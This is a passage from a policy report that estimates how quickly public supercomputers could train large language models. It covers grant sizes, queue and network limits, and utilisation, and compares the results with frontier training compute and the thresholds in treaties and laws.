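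JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI together provide about 430 million GPU-hours a year, counting each LUMI card as one GPU. If the grant lasts a year, it is at most about 2.3% of the four machines' time.

The consortium has finished one model on Leonardo. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports training on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 GPUs, 7% of the machine's total. For 9 billion parameters, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 40% more than BLOOM. At 30% utilisation, this would take 1.6 million GPU-hours, or a little over two months on those GPUs.

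EuroHPC has promised a single project a similar amount of computing. In February 2026 it announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters, which offered the winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU (2026)). In June, the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA. An earlier competition had divided 8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo among four start-ups.

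Raffi and colleagues list BF16 peaks for JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI that add up to 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The 2.5% share of that equals about 800 H100s running all year. At 40% utilisation, they would do 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Including EuroHPC's other machines would raise the figure. But host countries control part of the time on these computers, so the prize could be about half as large if "overall capacity" means only EuroHPC's own part.

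With 10^25 FLOP, EUROPA could train a dense 400-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, or ten tokens per parameter. Apertus was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size could be trained on far more tokens with the same grant, and EuroHPC suggested that design in its announcement.

For Japan, the comparison is an older run, Fugaku-LLM. If its training ran for about 15 days, as its reported speed implies, it used 5 million node-hours. Fugaku has so many nodes that this is less than 0.4% of its annual capacity.

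The table converts each amount to FLOP at 40% utilisation so that the grants can be compared, but that rate is optimistic for most of these teams. The table also includes the hours CSCS gave to Apertus and related models.

| Project | Machine | Machine time | Share of one year | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay, H100 partition | 574,564 GPU-hours | 4.5% | 8.2 × 10^23 |
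| AuroraGPT, 2025 | Aurora | 770,000 node-hours | 0.8% | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| AuroraGPT, 2026 | Aurora | 3 million node-hours | 3.2% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Veterans' health records, 2026 | Frontier and Aurora | 800,000 node-hours | 0.8% and 0.1% | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Gene and protein networks, 2026 | Frontier | 750,000 node-hours | 0.9% | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| OpenEuroLLM | four EuroHPC machines | over 10 million GPU-hours | about 2% | 0.3 to 1.4 × 10^25 |
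| EUROPA | EuroHPC machines | up to 2.5% of capacity | 2.5% | about 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Apertus and related models | Alps | over 10 million GPU-hours | 11% | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Apertus, a national flagship, received by far the largest share of its machine.

### Job limits, queues and maintenance

A project with a small share of a machine's annual hours can still use a large share of its chips at once. Lucie had 4.5% of the partition's annual hours but trained on 512 H100s, 35% of the partition. Running without a break, those chips would have used up Lucie's hours in 47 days. The campaign took about three months, so the chips were in use for roughly half of it. Queues, repairs and pauses to check results could account for the rest.

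Limits on job length waste little computing. If loading the model and restarting takes 20 minutes, a 12-hour limit like the one on Huginn's jobs wastes about 3% of the machine time. Waiting in the queue between jobs delays a run more. A run that needs 60 days of computing would take 120 such jobs, and if each waited six hours, the run would last 90 days. A centre can avoid most of this waiting by reserving nodes, as CSCS did for Apertus.

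Queue rules can also make a large grant hard to use up. AuroraGPT's 3 million node-hours would last 12 days on all of Aurora, or 59 days on the 20% of the machine that INCITE prefers its jobs to use. They would last eight months on 512 nodes, the size of the project's largest recent runs, and more than a year on 256 nodes.

Maintenance and idle time take up a modest share of capacity. Léobet and colleagues report that Jean Zay's chips are busy 85% to 94% of the time. The H100 partition loses about 1.4 million GPU-hours a year to repairs, empty slots between jobs and other gaps. That is more than twice what Lucie needed, but about a tenth of the partition's capacity.

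### Traffic from other users

Even a job with its own chips usually shares the network. In September 2026, Raffi and colleagues published the most detailed study so far of how much this sharing slows AI training on public machines. They wrote a program that sends the same messages between GPUs as real training would, but replaces the arithmetic with pauses timed according to the model and the chip's advertised speed. This let them run the same test on very different machines without installing and tuning full training software on each.

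The team imitated five ways of splitting a model, using designs that included Llama 3 70B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B. Each job first ran without the team's other test jobs, then alongside them. Most of the competing jobs were small and a few used around a thousand GPUs, a mix based on records from company clusters. The team ran more than 450 experiments, both on reserved parts of JUPITER, Leonardo, Alps and LUMI and through the normal queues, where other scientists' jobs were also running.

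The slowdowns varied widely with the machine and the model:

| Machine | Imitated training job | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Llama 3 70B on 224 GPUs, ordinary placement | about 15% on average |
| JUPITER | the same, with nodes grouped four to a network switch | about 5% on average |
| Leonardo | Mixtral on about 1,000 GPUs, normal queue | about 65% on average |
| Alps | Mixtral on 512 GPUs, normal queue | 10% or more in a few runs |
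| LUMI | large models split in several ways at once | none significant |

With a 65% slowdown, a 60-day training run would take 99 days. In the Leonardo tests, the scheduler had scattered the job over more than ten sections of the network. When the job stayed within three sections, the slowdown disappeared. LUMI probably did well because it has eight GPU units per node, twice as many as the others, which keeps more of the traffic inside the node.

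Some small jobs did far worse, including an eight-GPU test on Leonardo that ran 106 times slower than normal. Raffi and colleagues attribute much of this kind of variation to unstable communication software, which sometimes slowed jobs even without competition for the network. These jobs also had very short training steps, so a single late message could ruin a measurement. The calculations in each step of large language model training take much longer.

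The results probably overstate the effect on real training. On one LUMI node, an ordinary training program took about 2.5 times as long as the imitation because it does more work than the timed pauses represent, so communication would take up a smaller share of the total time. But each test lasted only minutes and none used more than about 2,700 GPUs, so the effect could be worse in a larger run lasting months.

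The size of the grant affects an estimate of capacity much more than traffic does. In the worst average in the table, traffic cuts a job's speed by about 40%, while a grant of 2% of the machine's year cuts the available computing by a factor of 50.

### Limits that the owner can change

Most of these limits come from policy rather than from the chips. A facility writes its own queue rules, and a government or funding body decides how to divide the hours. In the United States, the Department of Energy reserves 10% to 30% of the time on its leading machines for a second programme, ALCC, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The department could move hours between programmes without buying any hardware.

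Owners have already made exceptions for language models. BLOOM got dedicated nodes, Fugaku-LLM got government-reserved time, and Apertus got reassigned nodes. OpenEuroLLM was the first AI project to receive what EuroHPC calls "strategic access" to several of its centres, and Cineca, which runs Leonardo, uses the same term for EUROPA's prize. A private company had to lead any consortium entering that competition, so commercial developers can also use these publicly owned machines.

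Supercomputer operators set precedents for emergency use during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, RIKEN began giving coronavirus researchers time on Fugaku while engineers were still installing it, almost a year before the machine opened to ordinary users. That November, a European project used Cineca's Marconi100 and a supercomputer belonging to the Italian energy company Eni for 60 hours, testing more than 70 billion molecules as possible drugs.

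If all of JUPITER could sustain 40% utilisation on one model, it would do 2 × 10^24 FLOP in sixty hours. That is twice the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and five times the total used to train BLOOM. The 40% is an assumption, because no team has published a language model training run on the whole of JUPITER.

Taking over a machine for months would be harder. It would halt dozens of other projects, and on a EuroHPC machine the host country and the EU would both have a say. Apertus is the closest precedent, and it had to pause for other teams' work. A government that saw a model as a matter of national security might accept much more disruption, and could decide to within days. INCITE publishes its awards once a year, so an inspector relying on its lists could miss the takeover until the run was over. The inspector would find out much sooner from current records of which jobs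 are running and on how many nodes.

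## Counting the hardware: what public machines could train at full use

Fugaku and Alps rank ninth and tenth on the Top500 list, with scores less than 2% apart. But at the speeds the Fugaku-LLM and Apertus teams reached, all of Alps could train a language model about 12 times as fast as all of Fugaku. A better estimate of training capacity starts from the number of chips, their speed in 16-bit arithmetic and the share of that speed that training can use.

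### Why the Top500 ranking misleads

A machine's Top500 score is its speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves one very large set of equations in 64-bit numbers. Chips are faster in 16-bit numbers, by a factor that ranges from four for Fugaku's processor to nearly 15 for an H100.

Aurora, in fourth place, shows how the gap arises. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of circuit in each of the machine's Intel GPUs. Vector units do ordinary arithmetic on short rows of numbers, and matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers. Intel kept 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) on the vector units and designed the matrix units, which are eight times as wide, for shorter formats such as BF16. One GPU therefore peaks at about 52 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 458 trillion in BF16. Language model training spends most of its time on the matrix units,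 which HPL's 64-bit arithmetic cannot use.

The conversion from chips to training time takes three steps:

63,744 GPUs × 458 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 2.92 × 10^19 FLOP/s at peak

2.92 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 20% utilisation = 5.8 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP / (5.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s) = 1.7 × 10^6 seconds, or about 20 days

The 20% is roughly what AuroraGPT's recent runs achieved. Using Aurora's HPL score of 1.012 exaflops as its training speed would give an estimate of 114 days, nearly six times too long.

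No single correction factor would fix this, because HPL severely understates useful training speed on some machines and overstates it on others. With the utilisation figures in the table below, useful training speed is 7.6 times the HPL score on Alps, 2.3 times on Frontier, 0.8 times on LineShine and 0.6 times on Fugaku.

Frontier and Microsoft's Eagle, a company machine in seventh place, are a similar pair. Frontier's HPL score is 2.4 times as high as Eagle's, but their 16-bit peaks are almost the same, at 14.4 × 10^18 and 14.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The June table from TOP500 (2026) gives core counts instead of GPU counts, but it counts the processing blocks inside each GPU as cores, so Eagle's GPU count can be calculated. An Eagle node has 96 CPU cores and eight H100s with 132 blocks each, or 1,152 "cores", so the listed total of 2,073,600 means 1,800 nodes and 14,400 H100s.

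The mixed-precision benchmark, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work than HPL is. According to TOP500, El Capitan runs it 9.2 times as fast as HPL, and LineShine only 3.6 times as fast. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, has the largest gain, at 24.4 times. TOP500 (2025) put CHIE-4's mixed-precision speed at 3.3 exaflops, which implies an HPL score of about 0.14 exaflops, less than a third of Alps's.

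HPL-MxP is also an imperfect guide to training performance. Frontier and Aurora have almost the same score, although Aurora's 16-bit peak is twice as high. Frontier's score is 79% of its 16-bit peak, about twice the highest share reached in any published language model test on that machine. Training involves far more communication between chips than the benchmark does.

The ranking also omits some large machines, especially in China. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems on the November list and 163 American ones. New Sunway and CNIS are missing, as is Tianhe-3, which has more than 110,000 nodes and an FP64 peak of 1.6 exaflops according to *Unfolding an Atomistic World*. Three of the top ten machines belong to companies (Eagle and two owned by Eni), so only seven are public.

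### Twelve public machines at full use

The table's figures are for a single training run that uses the whole machine around the clock, without failures. "Measured" means that a team reached the utilisation shown with a language model on part of the machine. For other machines, the utilisation comes from a different kind of AI model or from similar hardware elsewhere. The 16-bit peaks of JUPITER, Alps, LUMI and Leonardo come from Raffi and colleagues, and the others are the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of one chip.

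| Machine | Chips | 16-bit peak (10^18 FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Basis for utilisation | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 45,000 | 44.1 | 25% | assumed, from Frontier | 10 | 105 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | 23.3 | 31% | assumed, from Alps | 16 | 160 |
| CNIS, China | 45,056 | 21.2 | 34% | assumed, from BaGuaLu-2 | 16 | 161 |
| Aurora, United States | 63,744 | 29.2 | 20% | measured on 5% of the machine | 20 | 198 |
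| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 10.6 | 31% | measured on 38% | 35 | 351 |
| Frontier, United States | 37,632 | 14.4 | 22% | measured on 44% | 36 | 365 |
| LineShine, China | 45,360 | 10.9 | 16% | image model on 90% | 66 | 661 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 5.4 | 31% | assumed, from Alps | 69 | 693 |
| LUMI, Finland | 11,912 | 4.6 | 35% | weather model on 34% | 72 | 725 |
| Leonardo, Italy | 13,824 | 4.3 | 32% | assumed, from BLOOM | 84 | 839 |
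| New Sunway, China | 96,000 | 5.3 | 19% | measured on these chips | 116 | 1,155 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 158,976 | 2.1 | 13% | measured in 2023 tests | 431 | 4,308 |

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10^24, which a machine would reach in a tenth of the time shown in the 10^25 column. El Capitan would pass that ceiling in about a day, and even Fugaku would in 43 days.

The chip counts are fairly reliable, but sources differ on nearly every large machine. Dongarra lists 11,424 nodes for El Capitan in one place and 11,520 in another. The table's 45,000 chips are based on the 11,250 nodes implied by the Top500 core count. For Frontier, the table uses the common figure of 9,408 nodes. The Top500 core count implies 9,604, and *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) gives 9,856. Some counts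 may include spare nodes, or centres may have added nodes later. Using the highest count would shorten Frontier's time by less than two days, so the uncertainty about utilisation matters far more.

El Capitan has the largest 16-bit capacity of the twelve machines. AMD rates each of its MI300A chips at about 981 trillion operations per second in BF16, nearly the same as an H100. El Capitan's utilisation figure is one of the least well supported, as the only published language model test on the same type of chip at an American public laboratory used 32 nodes. The 25% in the table lies between the 22% and 32% that two teams reached on Frontier, which has older AMD chips and the same kind of network. El Capitan's mixed-precision benchmark score is only 38% of its 16-bit peak, about half of Frontier's share, which is a reason not to assume more than 25%. El Capitan is also at a nuclear weapons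 laboratory, so freeing it to train a language model would mean interrupting weapons work.

For Frontier, the 32% comes from the trillion-parameter test, which used about 4% of the machine. That rate would cut the time to reach 10^25 operations from 36 days to 25. The 22% is a better basis for a whole-machine estimate because it comes from a run on nearly half of the machine, and communication takes up more of the time at that scale. Even 22% may be too high, because the speed the AxoNN team reported may include recalculated operations. If it does, the useful share is closer to 17% and the run would take about 49 days.

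For LineShine, the table uses the satellite image model's sustained speed, which is only a rough guide to language model training. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* presents that speed as the whole machine's AI training performance.

### A whole-machine test on Aurora

The best evidence that one training job can use nearly all of a machine this size comes from a weather model. For *AERIS*, a team led from Argonne trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes and sustained 10.21 exaflops. The team reports 38.4% utilisation, though the figure is 37% if each half-GPU is given its usual peak of 229 trillion operations per second. The measurement covers the whole training loop, including loading data and pooling gradients. At this speed, Aurora would reach 10^25 FLOP in 11 days, compared with 20 days in the table.

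The team avoided the batch-size limit that made it hard to fill Frontier. Its model divides each weather map into small windows and relates points only to others in the same window, so different nodes can work on different parts of one map. The windows shift between layers so that information can spread. Each copy of the model filled 720 nodes, so the whole job needed only 14 copies and a batch of 1,960 maps.

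Most language models relate each token to all the earlier ones in a passage, so engineers can't divide the work in quite this way. Even for weather, the speed depended on the configuration. A version with 80 billion parameters and a batch of only 260 maps reached 24% on 8,320 nodes. So *AERIS* is strong evidence that Aurora's chips and network can sustain a high 16-bit speed, but weaker evidence that a language model would run as fast on them.

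The team estimated that training the 40-billion-parameter model on 3 million samples at full speed would take about 15 hours. The run would use 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 40% more than BLOOM's training run. At 15 hours, it would be much shorter than the 20 days in the table, and a facility could fit it into a weekend.

Training a language model on a whole machine would probably require either a much larger batch or a much larger model than the runs so far. Apertus processed 16.8 million tokens per step on 4,096 chips, or about 4,100 tokens per chip. At the same load per chip, JUPITER would need 96 million tokens per step and El Capitan 184 million. A larger model needs more arithmetic per token, so it keeps the chips busy with fewer tokens. A 10^26 run might therefore suit these machines better than a smaller one, though no public centre has tested this.

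### If utilisation halves

Halving the utilisation doubles every training time in the table. To show how much this matters, the next table shows how many of the twelve machines could finish within four months (120 days) or a year. Erben and colleagues say a leading training run usually takes two to four months.

| Target | At the utilisation in the main table | At half that utilisation |
|---|---|---|
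| 10^25 FLOP in 120 days | 11 | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP in 120 days | 1 | 0 |
| 10^26 FLOP in a year | 6 | 3 |

Six machines could still reach 10^25 FLOP in 120 days: El Capitan, JUPITER, CNIS, Aurora, Alps and Frontier. El Capitan would take 21 days and Frontier 73. For 10^26 FLOP, El Capitan would take 210 days instead of 105, while JUPITER and CNIS would each take just under 11 months. The conclusion that several public machines could pass the EU's threshold is therefore fairly robust, but whether one could pass California's within a normal training period depends on a single assumed figure.

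A fall of this size is quite possible. In Zhou and colleagues' chemistry tests on CNIS and LineShine, going from an eighth of each machine to all of it with a fixed batch size cut efficiency almost in half. Mixture-of-experts models can do much worse, as in Yuan and colleagues' Frontier test, where utilisation was 5%. Less experienced teams also lose speed to poor settings. Jean Zay's newest partition would take about eight months to reach 10^25 FLOP at BLOOM's 32% utilisation, but more than three years at the 7% that the Lucie team achieved there.

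Breakdowns would add to all of these times. The Apertus team expected a repeat of its run to take 90 days, instead of 59 without interruptions. The same ratio would turn Alps's 35 days into 54, before any halving.

Lower precision could shorten some runs. Chips such as the GH200 and MI300A can do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit floating point (FP8) as in BF16, although training speeds up by less than that. The GPUs in Aurora, Frontier and LUMI have no circuits for FP8 arithmetic, so FP8 would mostly help the newer machines.

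### Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers

A dataset from the research group Epoch AI is the most detailed attempt to measure how much of the world's AI hardware is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study how the size and ownership of these machines have changed.

The team ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", then used GPT-4o to pick out the machines named in the articles. They added systems from GPU rental sites, a set of AI benchmark results and the Top500 list. They then looked up each machine by hand and recorded its chips, opening date, owner and location.

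To be included in the dataset, a machine needed to have chips suited to AI, all on one campus, and when it opened, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The dataset covers 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. As in the table above, Pilz and colleagues calculated performance by multiplying the number of chips by the advertised peak performance of each chip. They did not adjust for utilisation.

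"Trends in AI Supercomputers" reports that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. The 60% often given as the public share in 2019 is what remains after subtracting the companies' 40%, so it may include machines with mixed ownership.

The leading company systems also grew faster than the leading public ones, with performance increasing 2.7 times a year compared with 1.9 times. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles roughly every two years. For all the machines in each sector combined, Epoch AI gives growth rates of 2.7 times a year for companies and 1.8 for the public sector.

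These rates describe the trend over the period and do not exactly reproduce the shares. Six years of growth at 2.7 times a year for companies and 1.8 times for the rest would raise the companies' share from 40% in 2019 to 88%, somewhat more than the 80% that Pilz and colleagues found.

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a public machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 V100s and a combined 16-bit peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. (A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives 3.5 × 10^19, but that is ten times too high and contradicts their statement that the 2025 leader was more than 50 times as fast.) By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

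Colossus therefore had about 4.5 times the 16-bit peak of El Capitan. At the same assumed utilisation of 25%, Colossus would reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days and El Capitan in 105. Colossus also drew about 300 megawatts, ten times the power that Top500 lists for El Capitan, so a laboratory that wanted to match it would need a new power supply as well as more chips.

### What happened after early 2025

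Epoch AI has since renamed the dataset "GPU clusters", marked it as deprecated and directed users to a newer database of AI data centres. The new database covers individual sites, using satellite images and other evidence. Its scope is different, so it doesn't directly extend the sector shares into 2026. If each sector's growth rate had continued, the public share would have fallen to about 11% by the end of 2026, but a few very large machines could change this extrapolation.

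Public supercomputers seem to have fallen behind their own growth trend, at least among listed machines. El Capitan was running by late 2024, and two years of growth at 1.9 times a year would imply a public machine with a 16-bit peak of about 160 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly four times El Capitan's. No public machine in the table exceeds El Capitan's peak. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the top ten systems since June and only 27 new systems on the whole list, the fewest ever. Argonne's planned Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, would be well above the trend, though companies may own part of it.

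Private companies planned much larger machines. Epoch AI's old dataset lists a second phase of xAI's Colossus 2, planned for 2026, with 550,000 Blackwell chips and a 16-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 31 times El Capitan's. Epoch AI considered the plan likely, but the entry's split between two chip types is a guess, and the entry is not evidence that all the chips were running by December 2026.

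### What the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, a figure they checked against chip production and sales. They also found that the dataset included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. It covers Google's own chips particularly poorly, because Google keeps them for its own data centres and cloud customers and publishes little about where they are.

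The dataset probably overstates the public share, although its authors think the shares are broadly representative. Public centres usually announce their chip counts, and many submit Top500 results, while companies often keep this information secret. The dataset therefore probably includes a larger part of the world's public machines than of its private ones. In the extreme case that it included every public machine, a public share of just under 20% in a dataset covering 10% to 20% of the world total would mean a global public share of only 2% to 4%. The true figure for early 2025 probably lies between that and 20%.

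Secret government machines would shift the estimate in the opposite direction. CNIS shows that a state-linked machine can be twice as large as Alps without appearing in any ranking. To protect its sources, Epoch AI publishes its Chinese entries without names or links and rounds their specifications to one significant figure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a given Chinese machine is in the count or whether two entries describe the same one.

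The 1% rule also excludes many smaller public machines. When Colossus was the leader, a new system needed about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s to qualify, equal to roughly 2,000 H100s. Jean Zay's newest partition, with 1,456 H100s, would have fallen short. Leaving them out makes little difference to a global total, but enforcing Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored hardware would require a far more complete register.

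Ownership is also often unclear. The dataset has a mixed "Public/Private" category, which includes planned projects in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and France. The owner or host country may also not be the user. A government can rent time on a company's cloud, and a company can win time on a public machine, as some have through EuroHPC's competitions. The 80% figure therefore measures who owns the hardware, and companies' share of training could be higher or lower.

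The last problem is that a machine's chips may not all be able to work on one model. Epoch AI warns that some clusters lack the network for the most demanding AI work, and that many run tasks unrelated to AI. Its data record whether each entry's chips form a single cluster, and several of the largest planned sites are marked "unclear". Two machines with the same total peak can therefore differ greatly in the largest model they could train in a few months. Public supercomputers may do relatively well in this respect, because physics simulations also need fast links between thousands of nodes. Alps has run a single language model across about 1,000 nodes and New Sunway has run one across 96,000, which is better evidence of a usable network than a chip count.

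## How public capacity compares with frontier training

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and added that public estimates had typically been too high. El Capitan could do 10^26 FLOP in 105 days if it trained at 25% of its peak, as assumed earlier. The largest public machines are therefore closer to frontier training in raw compute than many outsiders had thought. How much that matters is disputed, because a leading model also depends on methods, data and experiments.

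### What leading models take to train

Kaplan's article discusses how AI companies could measure progress if they agreed to slow down. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, so a run's total compute is a weaker guide to a model's strength than it used to be. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also relays Kaplan's forecast that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever putting more than 10^26 FLOP into one run. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that many of the 2026 models took much less than that.

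Only Anthropic has the records behind these statements, and the disclosure supports its own policy request. Since June it has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of company models from hardware and pricing data, thinks Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov's comments appear under a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong.

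Nesov had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but after the disclosure cut that to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25. The new guess is based on half the hardware, the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and on training in BF16, which runs at half the speed of the 8-bit format in the old estimate.

The table adds two open models, with figures from Scher and colleagues, and Apertus for comparison.

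| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10^24 | outside estimate |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | 5 × 10^24 | outside estimate |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 6.7 × 10^24 | the team's own count |
| Opus 4 models | Anthropic | about 7.5 × 10^25 | Nesov's revised guess |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Anthropic | below 10^26 | company statement |
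| Fable 5.0 | Anthropic | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption |
| Anthropic's next large model | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's forecast |

The last row refers to a model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Nesov had expected a frontier model of that year to be trained with 6 × 10^27 FLOP, so this forecast has also dropped to a quarter of its earlier value.

Estimates for the other companies are even weaker. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), notes that it has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. Extending old trends has also failed before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model used to be roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. If OpenAI had continued that trend, which it did not, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the long first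 stage in which a model learns to predict text.

OpenAI's hardware gives a rough idea of how large a training run it could do. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the company had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used 5% of that for one 90-day run, at 40% utilisation, the run would total about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The 5% is an illustration, and there is no public information on what share OpenAI gives to its largest run.

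### Better methods on a fixed machine

A public machine usually keeps the same chips for years, while training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A team with current methods would then need only a sixth of the compute to reach the ability that a given run achieved a year earlier. Over two years the gain compounds:

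10^25 FLOP × 6 × 6 = 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP

By this estimate, a 10^25 FLOP run in late 2026 would produce a model about as good as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2024. Scher and colleagues use a slower historical rate of threefold a year, which gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The first figure is well above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the second is just below it, so whether the result exceeds the threshold depends on which rate is right.

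Alps would need 351 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at the utilisation the Apertus team measured. To train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in late 2024, it would now need 39 days at the slower rate of progress and 10 at the faster one. The Swiss centre could do this without adding chips, but it would need access to the best current methods.

These gains bring a fixed machine closer to any given level of ability, including one that a government considers dangerous, but no closer to the leading companies, which use the new methods too and often on larger runs. If an agreement stopped large training runs but not research, the frontier would stop advancing while efficient methods kept spreading, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research as well as chips.

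By their figures, a fixed compute limit would soon be too high. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold a year, the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 1.1 × 10^23 after two years to hold back the same ability. At a sixfold yearly fall, the ceiling would have to drop to 2.8 × 10^22, slightly less than Fugaku-LLM took. The limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would have to shrink to fewer than two chips at the slower rate and less than half of one at the faster. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

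Fast progress also puts a limit on how long a slow machine can usefully train one model. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources. A simple model shows why. Suppose a team needs a finished model by a certain date and has to settle its methods when training begins. Starting later leaves less machine time but allows better methods. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the amount of learning by the deadline is greatest when

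run length = 1 / ln(g) years

This gives about 11 months for g = 3 and a little under seven for g = 6. Four of the twelve public machines compared earlier could reach 10^26 FLOP within any of these limits: El Capitan, JUPITER, CNIS and Aurora. At half the assumed utilisation, only El Capitan would finish within nine months. The model is too strict in one respect, because a team can adopt some improvements during a run, as the Apertus team tried to do with 8-bit arithmetic.

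### Are public machines in range?

Within hours of Kaplan's article, backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post singles out *Plan A*, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. As backslashN understands it, the plan assumes that publishing better algorithms is safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier runs need less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes and that a pause could not last as long.

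The commenters' argument was more general, but it applies directly to supercomputers, because their owners already have large clusters with a legitimate purpose. McCandlish did not give a figure for "much less" than 10^26 FLOP. If some of the 2026 Claude models took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, El Capitan could do that much computing in 32 days, JUPITER in 48 and Alps in 105.

Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a team would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. This objection is strong for an ordinary university cluster but weaker for the largest public machines, since El Capitan could perform 10^26 FLOP in three and a half months. For those machines, the objection depends on whether a public team could get the newer methods.

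Companies guard those methods closely. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals would gain from this information even though they have plenty of chips.

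Apertus suggests how much this knowledge matters. The Swiss team used about 1.7 times as much compute as DeepSeek did for R1, yet R1 is far stronger, especially in maths and coding. Part of the difference comes from the Swiss team's deliberate choices, such as covering so many languages.

A company's compute figure may also leave out the benefit of distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than learning everything from raw text. Nesov suspects that one of the later Opus 4 models learned partly from Mythos in this way. A public laboratory that used the same number of FLOP without a stronger model to imitate would get a weaker model.

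Training methods do not stay secret forever, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters.) If inferior methods caused the whole delay, compensating for them would take 1.8 to 2.6 times as much compute, depending on the rate of progress. El Capitan would then need 190 to 280 days for a job that takes 105 with the best methods. An academic team might be further behind than Z.ai, the company that made GLM-5.3. Under *Plan A*, though, public teams would not be behind, because every developer would have to publish its research.

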